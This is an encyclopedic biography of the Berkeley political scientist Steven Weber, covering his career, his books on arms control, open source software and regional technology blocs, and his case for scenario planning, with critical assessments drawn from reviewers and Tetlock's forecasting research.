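# Steven Weber: political scientist, scenario planner and founder of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

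## Training, university posts and advisory work

Steven Weber is an American political scientist who has made his academic career at the University of California, Berkeley, where he joined the faculty in 1989. He published his first book on arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later became a professor in the university's School of Information, where he founded the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). He has also advised companies and governments, often using scenario planning, which involves writing several contrasting stories about the future and checking decisions against each one.

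His home discipline is international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. Much of his later work belongs to political economy, the study of how politics and markets shape each other. ITIF's *Steven Weber*, a biography posted around 2007 by a Washington think tank on technology policy, describes him as a specialist in international relations. In OpenIDEO's *Steve Weber*, a profile from about 2019 on a collaborative problem-solving website, he calls himself "a political economist".

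Weber's work on missiles and his later work on computer networks can be read as continuous, because arms control negotiators and network defenders face a similar problem: a rival whose intentions are unclear and whose weapons keep changing. His declared interests fit this reading. Years before the center existed, his ITIF biography listed national security, the effect of technology on defense and the political economy of software together as his subjects. He also stayed involved in arms control. In 2013 he chaired the committee for Nelson's *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, a Berkeley dissertation on shifting arms control from reducing risk to managing uncertainty.

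### Stanford and the question of a medical degree

Weber studied history and international development at Washington University in St. Louis, then medicine and political science at Stanford. His doctoral adviser at Stanford was Alexander George, whom he described as "a humble man who never lost sight of his convictions" (White 2021, *Meet Naazneen Barma*). George's best-known argument, in his 1993 book *Bridging the Gap*, was that foreign policy could benefit from scholarly expertise, provided that scholars understood the political pressures on policymakers. Weber took this argument to heart and later helped to run a project of the same name as the book.

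It is uncertain whether Weber also earned a medical degree at Stanford. Some online reference accounts list an M.D. beside his doctorate, but his own biographies describe his medical studies in a way that people who finish medical school usually don't. According to his old Berkeley web page, which SourceWatch's *Steven Weber* quotes at length, he "went to medical school at Stanford" and then did his Ph.D. in political science. The wording is almost the same in CITRIS's *Steven Weber*, from a University of California technology research institute, and in Carnegie Council's *Steven Weber*, from a New York organization concerned with ethics in international affairs.

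The evidence supports saying that Weber studied medicine, but not that he is a physician. The most telling document is *Steven Weber*, a profile from Analysis Group, a consulting firm that supplies experts for lawsuits. It lists only a Ph.D. and an M.A. under his education, both in political science. Because the profile also lists health care among his areas of expertise, the firm would have every reason to mention an M.D. if he held one. This is not proof, since short biographies do leave things out, and it would take a Stanford record to settle the matter. His medical training may still have influenced his research, because pharmaceuticals and health care recur among his interests for years afterwards.

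### Early years at Berkeley

In 1992, three years after arriving at Berkeley, Weber went to London as special consultant to the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The bank was about a year old, and its founding governments had created it to finance the move of formerly communist economies in central and eastern Europe toward markets. The appointment gave Weber, a scholar of the Cold War, a close view of that transition. The biographies do not describe his duties at the bank. His writing in the following decade turned to European integration, trade and finance, and included an article on the origins of EASDAQ, a new European stock market.

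He also held fellowships at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank and membership organization in New York, and at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which gives scholars time at Stanford for research. His biographies don't date either fellowship. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Steven Weber*, he was later a fellow of that Los Angeles research institute, in 2019–2020. The Carnegie Council lists him as an alumnus of its Global Ethics Fellows.

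At Berkeley, Weber was also an associate of the International Computer Science Institute and the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, and an affiliated faculty member of the Energy and Resources Group.

### The Institute of International Studies

Weber's first large administrative post was director of Berkeley's Institute of International Studies, which the university set up in 1955 to promote interdisciplinary research on international, comparative and policy questions. According to its own description from around 1999, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Institute of International Studies*, the institute gave small seed grants to clusters of faculty from different departments. The clusters then sought larger grants from foundations and ran linked seminars, workshops and working groups that included students. Endowment money from the Ford and Hewlett foundations paid for the institute's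 core work. The institute also produces *Conversations with History*, a series of hour-long interviews. Its executive director, Harry Kreisler, began the series in 1982, and Internet Scout, a guide to online resources, puts the total at more than 600 interviews.

Weber very probably became director in 2004, although CITRIS and the Carnegie Council both date his directorship from 2003 to 2009. His old Berkeley page, written in the spring of 2004, announced that he would take over on July 1 of that year. That is better evidence than a range of years recalled later, because it was written at the time and gives an exact day. *Michael John Watts*, a biography of Weber's predecessor from the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS), supports the later start, since it has Watts, a geographer, in the post from 1994 to 2004. Neither the page nor the biography contradicts the end date of 2009.

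Some of the institute's work under Weber was ordinary academic business, such as publishing the report of a May 2005 ethics conference. At the conference, specialists in law and conflict asked whether the laws of war and domestic criminal justice still suited contemporary conflicts, and whether states needed new rules. The institute's longest-lived project began with a few discontented graduate students.

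One of them was Naazneen Barma, who had come to Berkeley from the World Bank and was in her second week of doctoral study on September 11, 2001. She told White that a professor acknowledged the attacks would change the world and then sent the class back to its game theory textbook. Barma and a few others, including Ely Ratner and Brent Durbin, began discussing policy among themselves, more or less in secret, because an interest in policy could count against a young political scientist. Weber mentored the group. By Barma's account, he came to them as director of the institute, said he had some funding for doctoral students who wanted to talk about policy, and asked what they would like to do with it.

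They used it for the New Era Foreign Policy Conference, held at Berkeley in 2006, and invited students from the top 20 doctoral programs in political science in the United States. The money probably came from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. Carroll (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, reports that the foundation awarded Berkeley $350,000 in 2005 for a joint project with Duke University on global strategic challenges and foreign policy. Carroll names Weber and Bruce Jentleson of Duke as the leaders of the conference. The project's own history, Bridging the Gap's *Training for Public and Policy Engagement* (2026), credits the students with the initiative. Barma's recollection reconciles the two versions, because in it the students made the complaint and Weber provided the means.

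Bridging the Gap traces the format of the workshop's first meeting to Weber's work on strategy and decision-making. Participants had to assess the challenges and opportunities facing the United States over the medium term, set foreign policy objectives and recommend how to reach them. From 2007 the organizers built the workshop around imagined future worlds. One of these, "World Without the West", has nearly the same title as an article that Weber co-wrote for *The National Interest* in summer 2007.

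The conference became an annual workshop and then the core of a larger project, Bridging the Gap, which moved from Berkeley to Duke and in 2011 to American University in Washington. Weber co-directed it with Jentleson and James Goldgeier until shortly before April 2021, when White describes all three as senior advisors. The three also co-edited its Oxford University Press book series. By Carroll's count, about 480 people had attended its workshops for doctoral students and faculty by 2023. The doctoral workshop met for the twentieth time in fall 2025, and in January 2026 American University (2026) reported $2 million in support for the project.

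The workshop's effect on political science is harder to establish. Bridging the Gap surveyed its alumni in the spring of 2025, and nearly eight in ten respondents strongly agreed that its programs were important or valuable. Fewer than one in ten, however, said the workshop had influenced their research topic or methods "very much", although its main purpose was to help students find policy-relevant research questions. Alumni who liked the project were probably more likely to respond, so the lower figure is more believable. The organizers conclude that participants most valued the company of like-minded colleagues.

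### The School of Information

Weber's later posts were in Berkeley's School of Information, which studies how people and institutions use information and technology. For some years he was a professor both there and in political science. He headed the school at some point in the early 2020s, though the exact dates are unclear. In July 2018 Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, introduced him as a professor in both units and director of CLTC, with no dean's title. Lawfare's *Steven Weber*, a contributor biography that mentions COVID-19 and so dates from 2020 or later, lists him as associate dean. Wilson Center's *Steven Weber* gives the full title, Associate Dean and Head of School. His time in charge had presumably ended by June 2024, when Texas iSchool (2024) announced that its dean, Eric Meyer, was leaving to become dean of the Berkeley school.

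His present title is Professor of the Graduate School, which Berkeley uses for retired professors who remain active in research and teaching. Outsiders may take it for a post in a separate school for graduate students. Some holders, such as the geographer Gillian Hart, give it alongside "emerita". The title indicates that Weber still works, which the emeritus title alone would not, because under the University of California policy *Emeritus Titles* every professor becomes emeritus on retirement without having to meet any special criteria.

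At UC Merced, another campus in the university system, a dean may let emeritus professors use remaining research funds for up to three years if they have returned on a temporary appointment or are visibly active, for example through grants or supervising graduate students, according to *Emeritus and Recall Appointments*. Berkeley's terms may differ, but professors can stay active after retiring, so accounts that describe Weber as retired do not conflict with bylines that still call him a professor. He seems to have retired from his regular post before he gave up the cybersecurity center, since Scholars Strategy Network's *Steven Weber* lists him as both Professor of the Graduate School and faculty director of CLTC.

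### Consulting, litigation and research money

Weber has worked as an adviser for most of his career. By about 2007 he belonged to Global Business Network, a San Francisco consulting firm known for scenario planning, and was Senior Policy Advisor at the Glover Park Group, a Washington strategic communications and government affairs firm. According to a biography from the University of Toronto's Munk School, he also advised government agencies, multinational companies and international non-governmental organizations on foreign policy, risk, strategy and forecasting. He sat on the advisory boards of China Digital Times, a news site about China, and Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns on copyright and access to communications.

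Weber is now a partner at Breakwater Strategy, according to his byline in The Dispatch, an American political magazine. Arik Ben-Zvi, a co-founder of Glover Park, launched the firm as an offshoot of Glover Park in April 2019, within the advertising group WPP. It advertised help with crisis management, corporate reputation, the public positioning of executives and advocacy campaigns (Breakwater Strategy, 2019). The launch announcement presented Ben-Zvi and Max Gleischman, another Glover Park veteran, as the firm's leaders. Weber may have joined them through his earlier tie to Glover Park, though that tie does not indicate when.

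Consultants like Breakwater help companies get through political or reputational fights, which is quite different from detached risk analysis. Weber's work through Analysis Group has an even more partisan setting, because each expert in a lawsuit appears for one side. Analysis Group reports that he has been retained on behalf of technology companies in litigation to analyze how technologies fit together, including questions of data security and algorithms, but it doesn't name the companies or the cases.

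Weber has also worked with and received research funding from several technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, according to his author's note in the *Author Archives* of Technical.ly, a news site that covers local technology industries. The note gives no sums, dates or projects, so readers cannot tell from it which of his publications, if any, the money supported. In his later work, Weber writes about intellectual property, competition between national technology industries and the rules that governments set for them, all subjects in which both companies have large interests. The disclosure is a reason to check his arguments on those subjects more carefully than usual, though it is not evidence that a sponsor shaped them.

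## Books on cooperation, open source and the world economy

Weber often returns in his books to the problem of how people or governments cooperate when nobody can force them to. *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control* (1991) covers two nuclear rivals, while his best-known book, *The Success of Open Source* (2004), covers thousands of programmers, most of whom never meet. He based both on detailed case studies. His three later books, on American foreign policy, illicit trade and the geography of business, rely more on argument and example, so they need to be checked differently.

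### Arms control as a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the arms race version, two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. If both hold back, both save money and neither falls behind. But each does better by building, whatever the other does, because building brings an advantage if the rival holds back and prevents a disadvantage if the rival builds. Both therefore build, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

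Cooperation becomes easier when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed this with computer tournaments around 1980. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated on its first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

Weber extended Axelrod's approach to three real weapons: antiballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles; multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry warheads to several targets; and antisatellite weapons. Weber found that governments used many strategies that broadly resembled tit for tat, but only those close to what he called "enhanced contingent restraint" promoted cooperation. Under contingent restraint, a government holds back a weapon on condition that its rival does too. A government can also threaten to build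 until its rival gives in. Both policies are conditional and could pass for tit for tat, so Weber's finding implies that reciprocity alone does not produce agreement.

The clearest success among his cases was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defenses. The two countries failed to stop MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a history from the Wilson Center, traces that failure through the arms talks of 1970–1972 and blames a "MIRV mistake" by Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger. The two governments never signed a treaty limiting antisatellite weapons.

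Having only three cases makes it hard to separate the effect of strategy from the effect of the weapons. Satellites can photograph the large radars that a missile defense needs but can't count the warheads inside a missile. Easier verification might therefore explain the 1972 treaty just as well as Weber's strategy does. Other scholars give much of the credit to American arms control experts, whose ideas spread to Moscow.

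A signed treaty is also weak evidence of reciprocity. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes this point about START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It argues that the two sides had different ideas of stability and that Washington's won, whereas scholars had long attributed the treaty to a shared idea. START I was not among Weber's cases, but the same doubt applies to any agreement between unequal parties.

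### The puzzle of open source

Anyone may read, change and pass on the code of open source software under its license. Its programmers argued by email and kept the emails, which gave Weber much better evidence than the secret records and self-serving memoirs that scholars of arms control work with. "It's like having access to every classified document you could ever imagine," he said in CIO Insight's interview *Open Source, Open Market for Ideas* (2005).

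Most software companies sell programs as machine code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and keep secret the source code, which programmers write and can read. In a draft of the first chapter of *The Success of Open Source* (2003), Weber compares this to Coca-Cola: a customer can drink it but can't work out the formula and sell an improved version. The secrecy lets the company charge for its software, and the income pays the programmers. Open source licenses give up this protection by letting anyone obtain the source code, alter it and distribute the result without paying a royalty.

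Standard economic theory predicts that open source software will hardly exist. Anyone can download the Linux operating system, and doing so doesn't leave less of it for others. Economists expect people to produce too little of goods like this, because each person does better by waiting for others to do the work. Yet when Weber was writing, Apache, an open source program that delivers web pages, ran more than 65% of active websites. In 2001, IBM had committed $1 billion to Linux and other open source programs.

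The size of these programs makes the puzzle harder. Weber draws on Frederick Brooks, who observed in a classic study of programming that adding people to a late project usually makes it later. Ten programmers form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190, so doubling the staff more than quadruples the chances of misunderstanding. Companies use managers to handle this. Weber wanted to know why volunteers contribute at all, and how they coordinate without a boss to assign work or prices to guide it.

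### Why programmers contribute

Many contributors start by fixing a fault in a program they need for their own work. They lose nothing by sharing the repair, and they may enjoy the work or earn the respect of other programmers. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole had explained contributions mainly by reputation, since good code that everyone can inspect helps its author find jobs and investors.

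Weber thought reputation mattered to programmers, but that it could not explain why they cooperated. If they cared mainly about fame, he reasoned, ambitious ones would challenge Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, or split off their own version to lead. He found no significant example of either in Linux's history. This is a good test, but Weber weakened it by also arguing that a breakaway project divides the audience, which gives a programmer who wants fame an excellent reason to stay in the largest project.

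### Leaders, licenses and the threat of a split

Weber argues that open source projects have leaders, contrary to the popular picture. Torvalds made the final decisions about Linux and handed parts of it to trusted programmers, whom the community called lieutenants. A committee ran Apache. In *Open Source Projects as Voluntary Hierarchies*, a review of the book, Stalder (2006) calls this arrangement a voluntary hierarchy, a term Weber never quite uses, because contributors accept a place in it for their own benefit and the leader depends on them more than they depend on the leader.

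Weber's view of property explains this balance of power. An ordinary owner has the right to exclude other people, but Weber argues that property in open source is a right to distribute. The founder of a project therefore can't stop anyone from taking the code and starting a rival version under new leadership, which programmers call forking. Forking is legally easy but hard in practice, because the rival has to draw people away from a larger community that finds and repairs faults faster. Forks are rare as a result, but the possibility keeps leaders attentive. Torvalds, for example, took great care to explain his decisions.

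Technical design reduces the number of disputes that leaders have to settle. Linux programmers divide the software into modules, which they can change separately as long as the connections between them still work. When someone breaks the community's rules, other programmers criticize that person in public or stop cooperating with them. A shunned programmer can still use Linux but has to solve problems alone.

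It is less clear how much the licenses matter. Linux's license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on its source code under the same terms, while Apache's lets a company put the code in a closed product. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in August 2005, noted that both projects had succeeded, which makes it hard to credit their success to any particular idea of property. This is a serious objection, because Weber introduces the book as being about property. His account of leadership needs little from the licenses beyond permission to fork, which both give. But Lessig is right that Weber does not show how much the law adds to custom.

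### Anti-rival goods

Weber's main contribution to the theory is the idea of an anti-rival good, which becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Lessig gives the example of English, which becomes more useful to existing speakers with each new speaker. P2P Foundation's *Anti-Rivalness of Free Software* reproduces the passage in which Weber gives two reasons why software can be anti-rival. People who run the same system can exchange files more easily. A larger group of users also uses the software in more varied ways, so someone is more likely to find any given fault, which a programmer can then fix.

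The second reason changes the usual view of free riders, people who use a good without helping to produce it. If 1% of a program's users report a fault, growth from 1,000 users to 10,000 raises the number of reports from 10 to 100. The other 99% cost the project almost nothing, because copying software is nearly free.

However, somebody has to read those 100 reports. If each one takes half an hour, growth has turned five hours of work into 50, some of it spent on duplicates, while the number of maintainers may not have grown. Weber recognized part of this problem when he wrote that free riders help only if a core group already does the work. He expected larger communities to be more likely to contain such a group. That is plausible for Linux, which is prestigious and interesting to work on, but much less so for dull software that other programs depend on.

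Later evidence supports the objection. *Networks of (anti-)trust* cites several large comparisons of open source projects, including one from 2003 in which the median project had a single contributor. It also describes a failure in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program with only a few maintainers. At the end of 2011, one of them made a faulty change that created the Heartbleed security hole, which lasted 27 months. Growth in the number of users helps to find only the faults that people notice, and OpenSSL's vast number of ordinary users had nothing to report because a hole of this kind does not disturb them.

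The median figure shows that Linux and Apache are unusual, but not that open source usually fails, since many one-person projects are experiments that nobody else needs. Weber studied Linux and Apache because they had succeeded. Case studies of successes can prove that a way of working is possible and explain how it operates, but not how often it works or which features made the difference, because failed projects may have had the same features.

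### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers admired the book, and their sharpest criticisms were about how Weber interpreted his evidence. Stalder thought his appeal to efficiency was nearly circular, because it explained projects' success by their efficiency but judged their efficiency by whether they succeeded. He also noted that programmers duplicate a lot of work, producing countless versions of Linux and music players, although Weber describes a community that hates to solve the same problem twice.

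Truscello (2006), in *How do you define "success"?*, objects to Weber's treatment of the free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded on the principle that users have a right to source code. Weber presents the movement as moral and anticommercial, and open source as practical. Truscello argues that Stallman's Free Software Foundation objects only to closing the code, not to selling software, and that choosing a business-friendly license is also an ethical decision.

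The dispute affects how to read a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 34.2% of free software developers gave "code should be open" as their main reason for contributing. Weber took this to mean that they believed open code is better code. Truscello saw no basis for ruling out a moral belief, and the wording supports him, since "should" can have either meaning.

Weber was more careful about extending his argument to other industries. In 2005 he told CIO Insight that open source had raised doubts about the drug industry's claim that innovation depends on strict patents, but had not disproved it. He described biotechnology researchers who abandoned promising work because they would have needed permission from too many patent holders. He admitted that he had only anecdotes about this and no measurement of the loss.

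### Three books of argument

Weber's later books are written for decision-makers as much as for other scholars. In the preface to *Bloc by Bloc*, Weber (2019) writes that he has come to believe the most valuable social science is "urgent" and bears directly on what people care about. Such books can point out a pattern early and make forecasts that events later confirm or refute, but they can't show that the pattern is general, because the author picks the examples.

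He wrote *The End of Arrogance* (2010) with Bruce Jentleson, his partner in the Bridging the Gap project. According to Publishers Weekly, they identify five ideas that dominated world politics in the twentieth century: that peace is better than war, one benign leading power better than a balance of power, capitalism better than socialism, democracy better than dictatorship, and Western culture better than others. Weber and Jentleson argue that the United States can no longer take agreement on these ideas for granted and has to compete for it. They cite Singapore, among other examples, as a country where a repressive government has brought prosperity, and contend that much of the world would prefer such a government to a democratic one that fails to raise living standards.

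The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls the book powerful in its review, *The End of Arrogance*. The reviewer for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, accepts that power has shifted but sees open questions about what kind of challenge this poses for the United States. The argument is weakest where it moves from power to belief. Singapore's success shows that a government can restrict politics and still make its people rich, but not what people elsewhere would choose. Citizens who can't freely replace their government may put up with it without preferring it. Surveys across many countries would be better evidence.

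*Deviant Globalization* (2011), a collection of essays that Weber edited with Nils Gilman and Jesse Goldhammer, covers drug smuggling, human trafficking, the organ trade, malware and international gangs. The editors treat these businesses as a fundamental part of globalization that relies on the same container ships and air travel as legal trade. If they are right, governments can't easily suppress smuggling without slowing ordinary commerce. The essays describe one trade after another and give good evidence that illicit business is widespread and adaptable, but poor evidence of its size, because smugglers don't publish accounts. Without reliable totals, nobody can say whether illicit trade is fundamental to the world economy or a persistent fringe of it.

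### *Bloc by Bloc* and the division of technology markets

*Bloc by Bloc* revises an idea that Weber had helped to develop, the globally integrated enterprise, a company that places each task wherever in the world it can best be done. He advised IBM's strategy group in the early 2000s while it worked out the concept, but by 2019 he thought the concept obsolete. He argues that the world economy is breaking into regions that are closely linked internally and more loosely linked to each other. He attributes this to economic nationalism, the growing importance of data, and the decline of the international standards that the United States had dominated since the Second World War.

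Governments set the borders of these regions through technology rules and standards, above all rules on how data may move, so the regions need not follow geography. Japan, for example, is in East Asia but belongs to America's technological region. Weber expects the new order to bring faster growth and also a higher risk of war, because the major powers will depend on each other less. His idea of a region is too flexible, since any two countries share some rules and differ on others, and an observer can usually draw the blocs afterward to fit whatever happened.

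For that reason the book's most useful passage is its forecast about Apple. Weber wrote that by 2025 the company would run at least three largely self-contained systems, each with its own design, production and distribution, instead of designing products in California, building them in China and shipping them around the world. This did not happen. Apple still designed mainly in California in 2025, and that May its chief executive, Tim Cook, said he expected most iPhones sold in the United States that quarter to come from India. Moving assembly out of China reduces Apple's political risk, but Apple still makes phones in Asia for American buyers.

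The forecast looks more accurate for software. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in 2024 but did not offer them in mainland China in 2025, because it needed official approval and a Chinese partner there. The same product therefore had different features depending on whose rules applied, much as Weber had expected.

American controls on AI chips support his claim that political rules now shape economic geography. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access by political trust, regardless of distance. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, and through 2026 the government has loosened some restrictions on China and tightened others.

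But the controls also show that the chip industry is far from divided into separate regional systems. They hurt China because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. They would do little harm to a country with a complete chip industry of its own. The controls may yet produce the division Weber predicted, since they give China a strong reason to build such an industry.

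OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, while Chinese AI models spread more freely across borders. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download and modify, and developers in many countries did so. Weber's earlier work on open source helps explain this difference. A government can block a foreign service fairly easily, but it is much harder to keep out code that everyone has the right to distribute.

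## Scenario planning: the method and Weber's case for it

As an adviser, Weber has recommended scenario planning for more than 30 years. The method involves considering several futures at once, unlike his forecast about Apple, which named one outcome and one date. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the American military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

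Global Business Network (GBN) sold Shell's approach to other companies. Veterans of Shell's planning group and of SRI, a Californian research institute, founded it in 1987. Monitor, a larger consulting firm, later bought GBN, and Deloitte then bought Monitor. GBN also had a network of outside thinkers who took part in its work with clients. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, had looked for similar "remarkable people" who sensed change early and thought unconventionally.

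ITIF's biography calls Weber a member of GBN, which probably means that he belonged to this network, not that he was an employee or a founder. It mentions no project he worked on there. His experience of the method went beyond GBN. According to his speaker profile at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity industry event, he has used scenario planning with over a hundred companies and government organizations. The profile names none of them, but the figure is believable, since it comes to about three a year.

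### How planners build and use scenarios

Planners start with a decision. Suppose a ferry company has six old diesel ferries. It can order six electric ones now, order two and pay for the right to buy four more later, or repair the old ones.

The planners then list the forces that could affect the result, such as fuel prices, tourism, wages and a proposed bridge. The Uncertainty Project's *Scenario Planning* advises limiting the stories to events outside the organization. This separates the conditions the company faces from the choices it is testing.

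Next the planners rank the forces by impact and uncertainty. An aging population may matter a great deal, but it is fairly predictable, so it belongs in every story. The planners look for forces that rank high on both. For the ferry company, these are the bridge, which the government may or may not build, and the price of diesel, which may be high or low. Together they give four combinations.

The planners turn each combination into a story that explains how it came about. In one, the government runs short of money and cancels the bridge, diesel stays expensive, and the electric ferries run full at low cost. In another, the bridge opens in the eighth year, commuters switch to their cars, and the company relies on freight and tourists. The planners also name early signs of each story. For instance, if the legislature pays for a survey of the seabed, the bridge has become more likely.

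Finally, they test the decision in each story. The profits below are invented, in millions of dollars over 15 years.

| Scenario | Six electric ferries now | Two now, four optional | Repair the old ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge, expensive diesel | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| No bridge, cheap diesel | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Bridge, expensive diesel | −60 | 5 | −30 |
| Bridge, cheap diesel | −80 | −5 | 15 |

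Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* calls a strategy robust if it works in several scenarios and brittle if it fails when events don't go as expected. Ordering six ferries is brittle, because it loses heavily if the bridge opens. Ordering two is the best choice in only one scenario, but it never loses more than $5 million.

To choose using the table, the company still has to judge how likely the bridge is. If diesel is equally likely to be cheap or expensive, ordering six ferries has the higher average profit only when the chance of no bridge exceeds about 90%. Managers who would have ordered six without much thought now have to ask whether they are that sure there will be no bridge.

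### Why a detailed scenario is not a forecast

A good story needs detail, but every added detail makes the story less likely to come true as written. Suppose a scenario includes three independent developments, each with a 70% chance of happening. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the scenario will probably be wrong somewhere even though each development is likely. If the developments tend to occur together, the combined chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 70%.

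Readers easily miss this, because detail makes a story more convincing. The four combinations in the ferry example cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%. The probabilities of the four stories add up to less, since the government could also drop the bridge for a reason that isn't in any of them. A scenario can therefore be useful without coming true, which makes it hard to say when one has failed.

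### The argument from political science

Weber's theoretical case for scenarios began as a criticism of his own discipline. He published "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" in 2000 with Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, and the four repeated the argument in *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007). They wrote that scholars of international relations had kept their distance from policy to be more scientific, yet five decades of well-funded work had produced very few useful results that anyone could hold with confidence. They considered even the best-supported generalizations, such as that neighboring states are more likely to fight, close to trivial and subject to important exceptions.

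Physics is easier than the study of politics partly because a planet does not change its orbit when astronomers publish a prediction, while a government that reads a forecast of war may act to prevent it. The four scholars preferred evolutionary biology as a guide to reasoning about politics. Biologists can explain how a species arose without being able to predict the next one, because chance events alter what follows. A scenario applies this reasoning to the future by tracing how known forces and chance events could combine. The four also rejected theories in which history has a fixed destination, such as Alexander Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable.

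They were right that political science has few laws, but a forecaster only needs odds that are better than a guess. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by collecting experts' political and economic predictions over almost 20 years. According to Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. But simple formulas that extended recent trends beat the experts, and more complex statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Politics and economics were regular enough for some forecasting, at least over the periods Tetlock studied.

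### Risk and radical uncertainty

Weber made his case to managers in July 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning Amid Radical Uncertainty*. He distinguishes risk, which has boundaries and relevant data, from radical uncertainty, in which events are so far outside past experience that nobody can estimate the probabilities. A car insurer faces risk. It doesn't know which drivers will crash, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can set a price. Weber argues that people become anxious and stop making decisions under radical uncertainty.

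He blamed the Trump administration's first six months for creating this condition in the United States. In April 2025 the S&P 500 stock index rose 9.5% in one day and fell 3.5% the next. Walmart declined to give earnings guidance for a quarter, and United Airlines published two different profit forecasts. Of these examples, only Walmart's decision fits his description. Investors who moved prices by 9.5% in a day were not paralyzed, and United did some scenario planning of its own by publishing two forecasts.

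The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight. Weber credits risk with creating opportunities but finds nothing positive in radical uncertainty. Knight, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), thought uncertainty makes profit possible because people who disagree about the future make different choices. His view arguably gives managers a better reason to plan, since a company that can still act while its rivals hesitate has an advantage.

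Weber also denies that best-case and worst-case scenarios exist, because every future mixes good and bad in ways people fail to foresee. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a company with one plan and one measure of success can rank its scenarios, as each column of the ferry table shows. But expensive diesel without a bridge is the best case only for a company that has bought electric ferries, and a poor one for a company that repaired its old ships. Avoiding best and worst cases is also sensible because managers given a best, a worst and a middle case are tempted to treat the middle one as the forecast. Rework's *Scenario Planning*, a business guide, lists choosing a "most likely" scenario as a typical way the method fails.

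Weber recommends considering more possibilities. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary, the article warns against overreacting to short-term signals and clinging to false certainty, and advises leaders to map uncertainties "further than seems plausible" instead.

### Tetlock's experiment and the reply to it

Tetlock, who had co-edited a 1996 book that included a chapter by Weber on counterfactuals, found that imagining more futures can make people's judgment worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described an exercise in which experts considered whether Canada would break up. When he asked only whether it would, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided the possibilities into detailed branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness, and the experts' probabilities added up to 158%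 on average.

The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities reached a total of 209%. Planners often correct such totals by scaling them back to 100%, but Collins reports that this did not restore the foxes' original estimates. Their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialized in the subject made the largest errors. Tetlock's explanation was that vivid, plausible stories made it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

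Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how events turned out, and Tetlock ran the exercise on only two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point. If a few more of them had voted yes, experts who had raised their estimates of a breakup might have looked more accurate.

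Defenders of scenarios reply that the method is meant to widen attention and doesn't require planners to assign probabilities. Paul Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, compare it to a flight simulator, which prepares pilots for emergencies without predicting any. This answers part of Tetlock's criticism, since people don't judge a simulator by whether the emergencies it simulates happen. But training time is limited, and airlines can use accident records to choose which emergencies to practice. A company facing radical uncertainty has no such records. If it spends money on the most vivid scenario, it has in effect treated that scenario as highly likely, even if no one assigned it a probability.

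The evidence that scenarios widen attention is mixed. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where in 2006 a planning team presented scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and replaced the scenarios with their own. Yet the center later adopted much of what the team had proposed, including partnerships with industry. The scenarios may have helped, but in 2006 NASA also began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft, which would have pushed the center in the same direction.

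Chermack and colleagues also summarize a study of 24 large Australian companies' climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built or used the scenarios, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. The research review *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that scenarios improve forecasting accuracy only in some circumstances. In one experiment, people who saw a scenario that contradicted their first one became more confident in their original predictions, when a planner would want them to become less confident.

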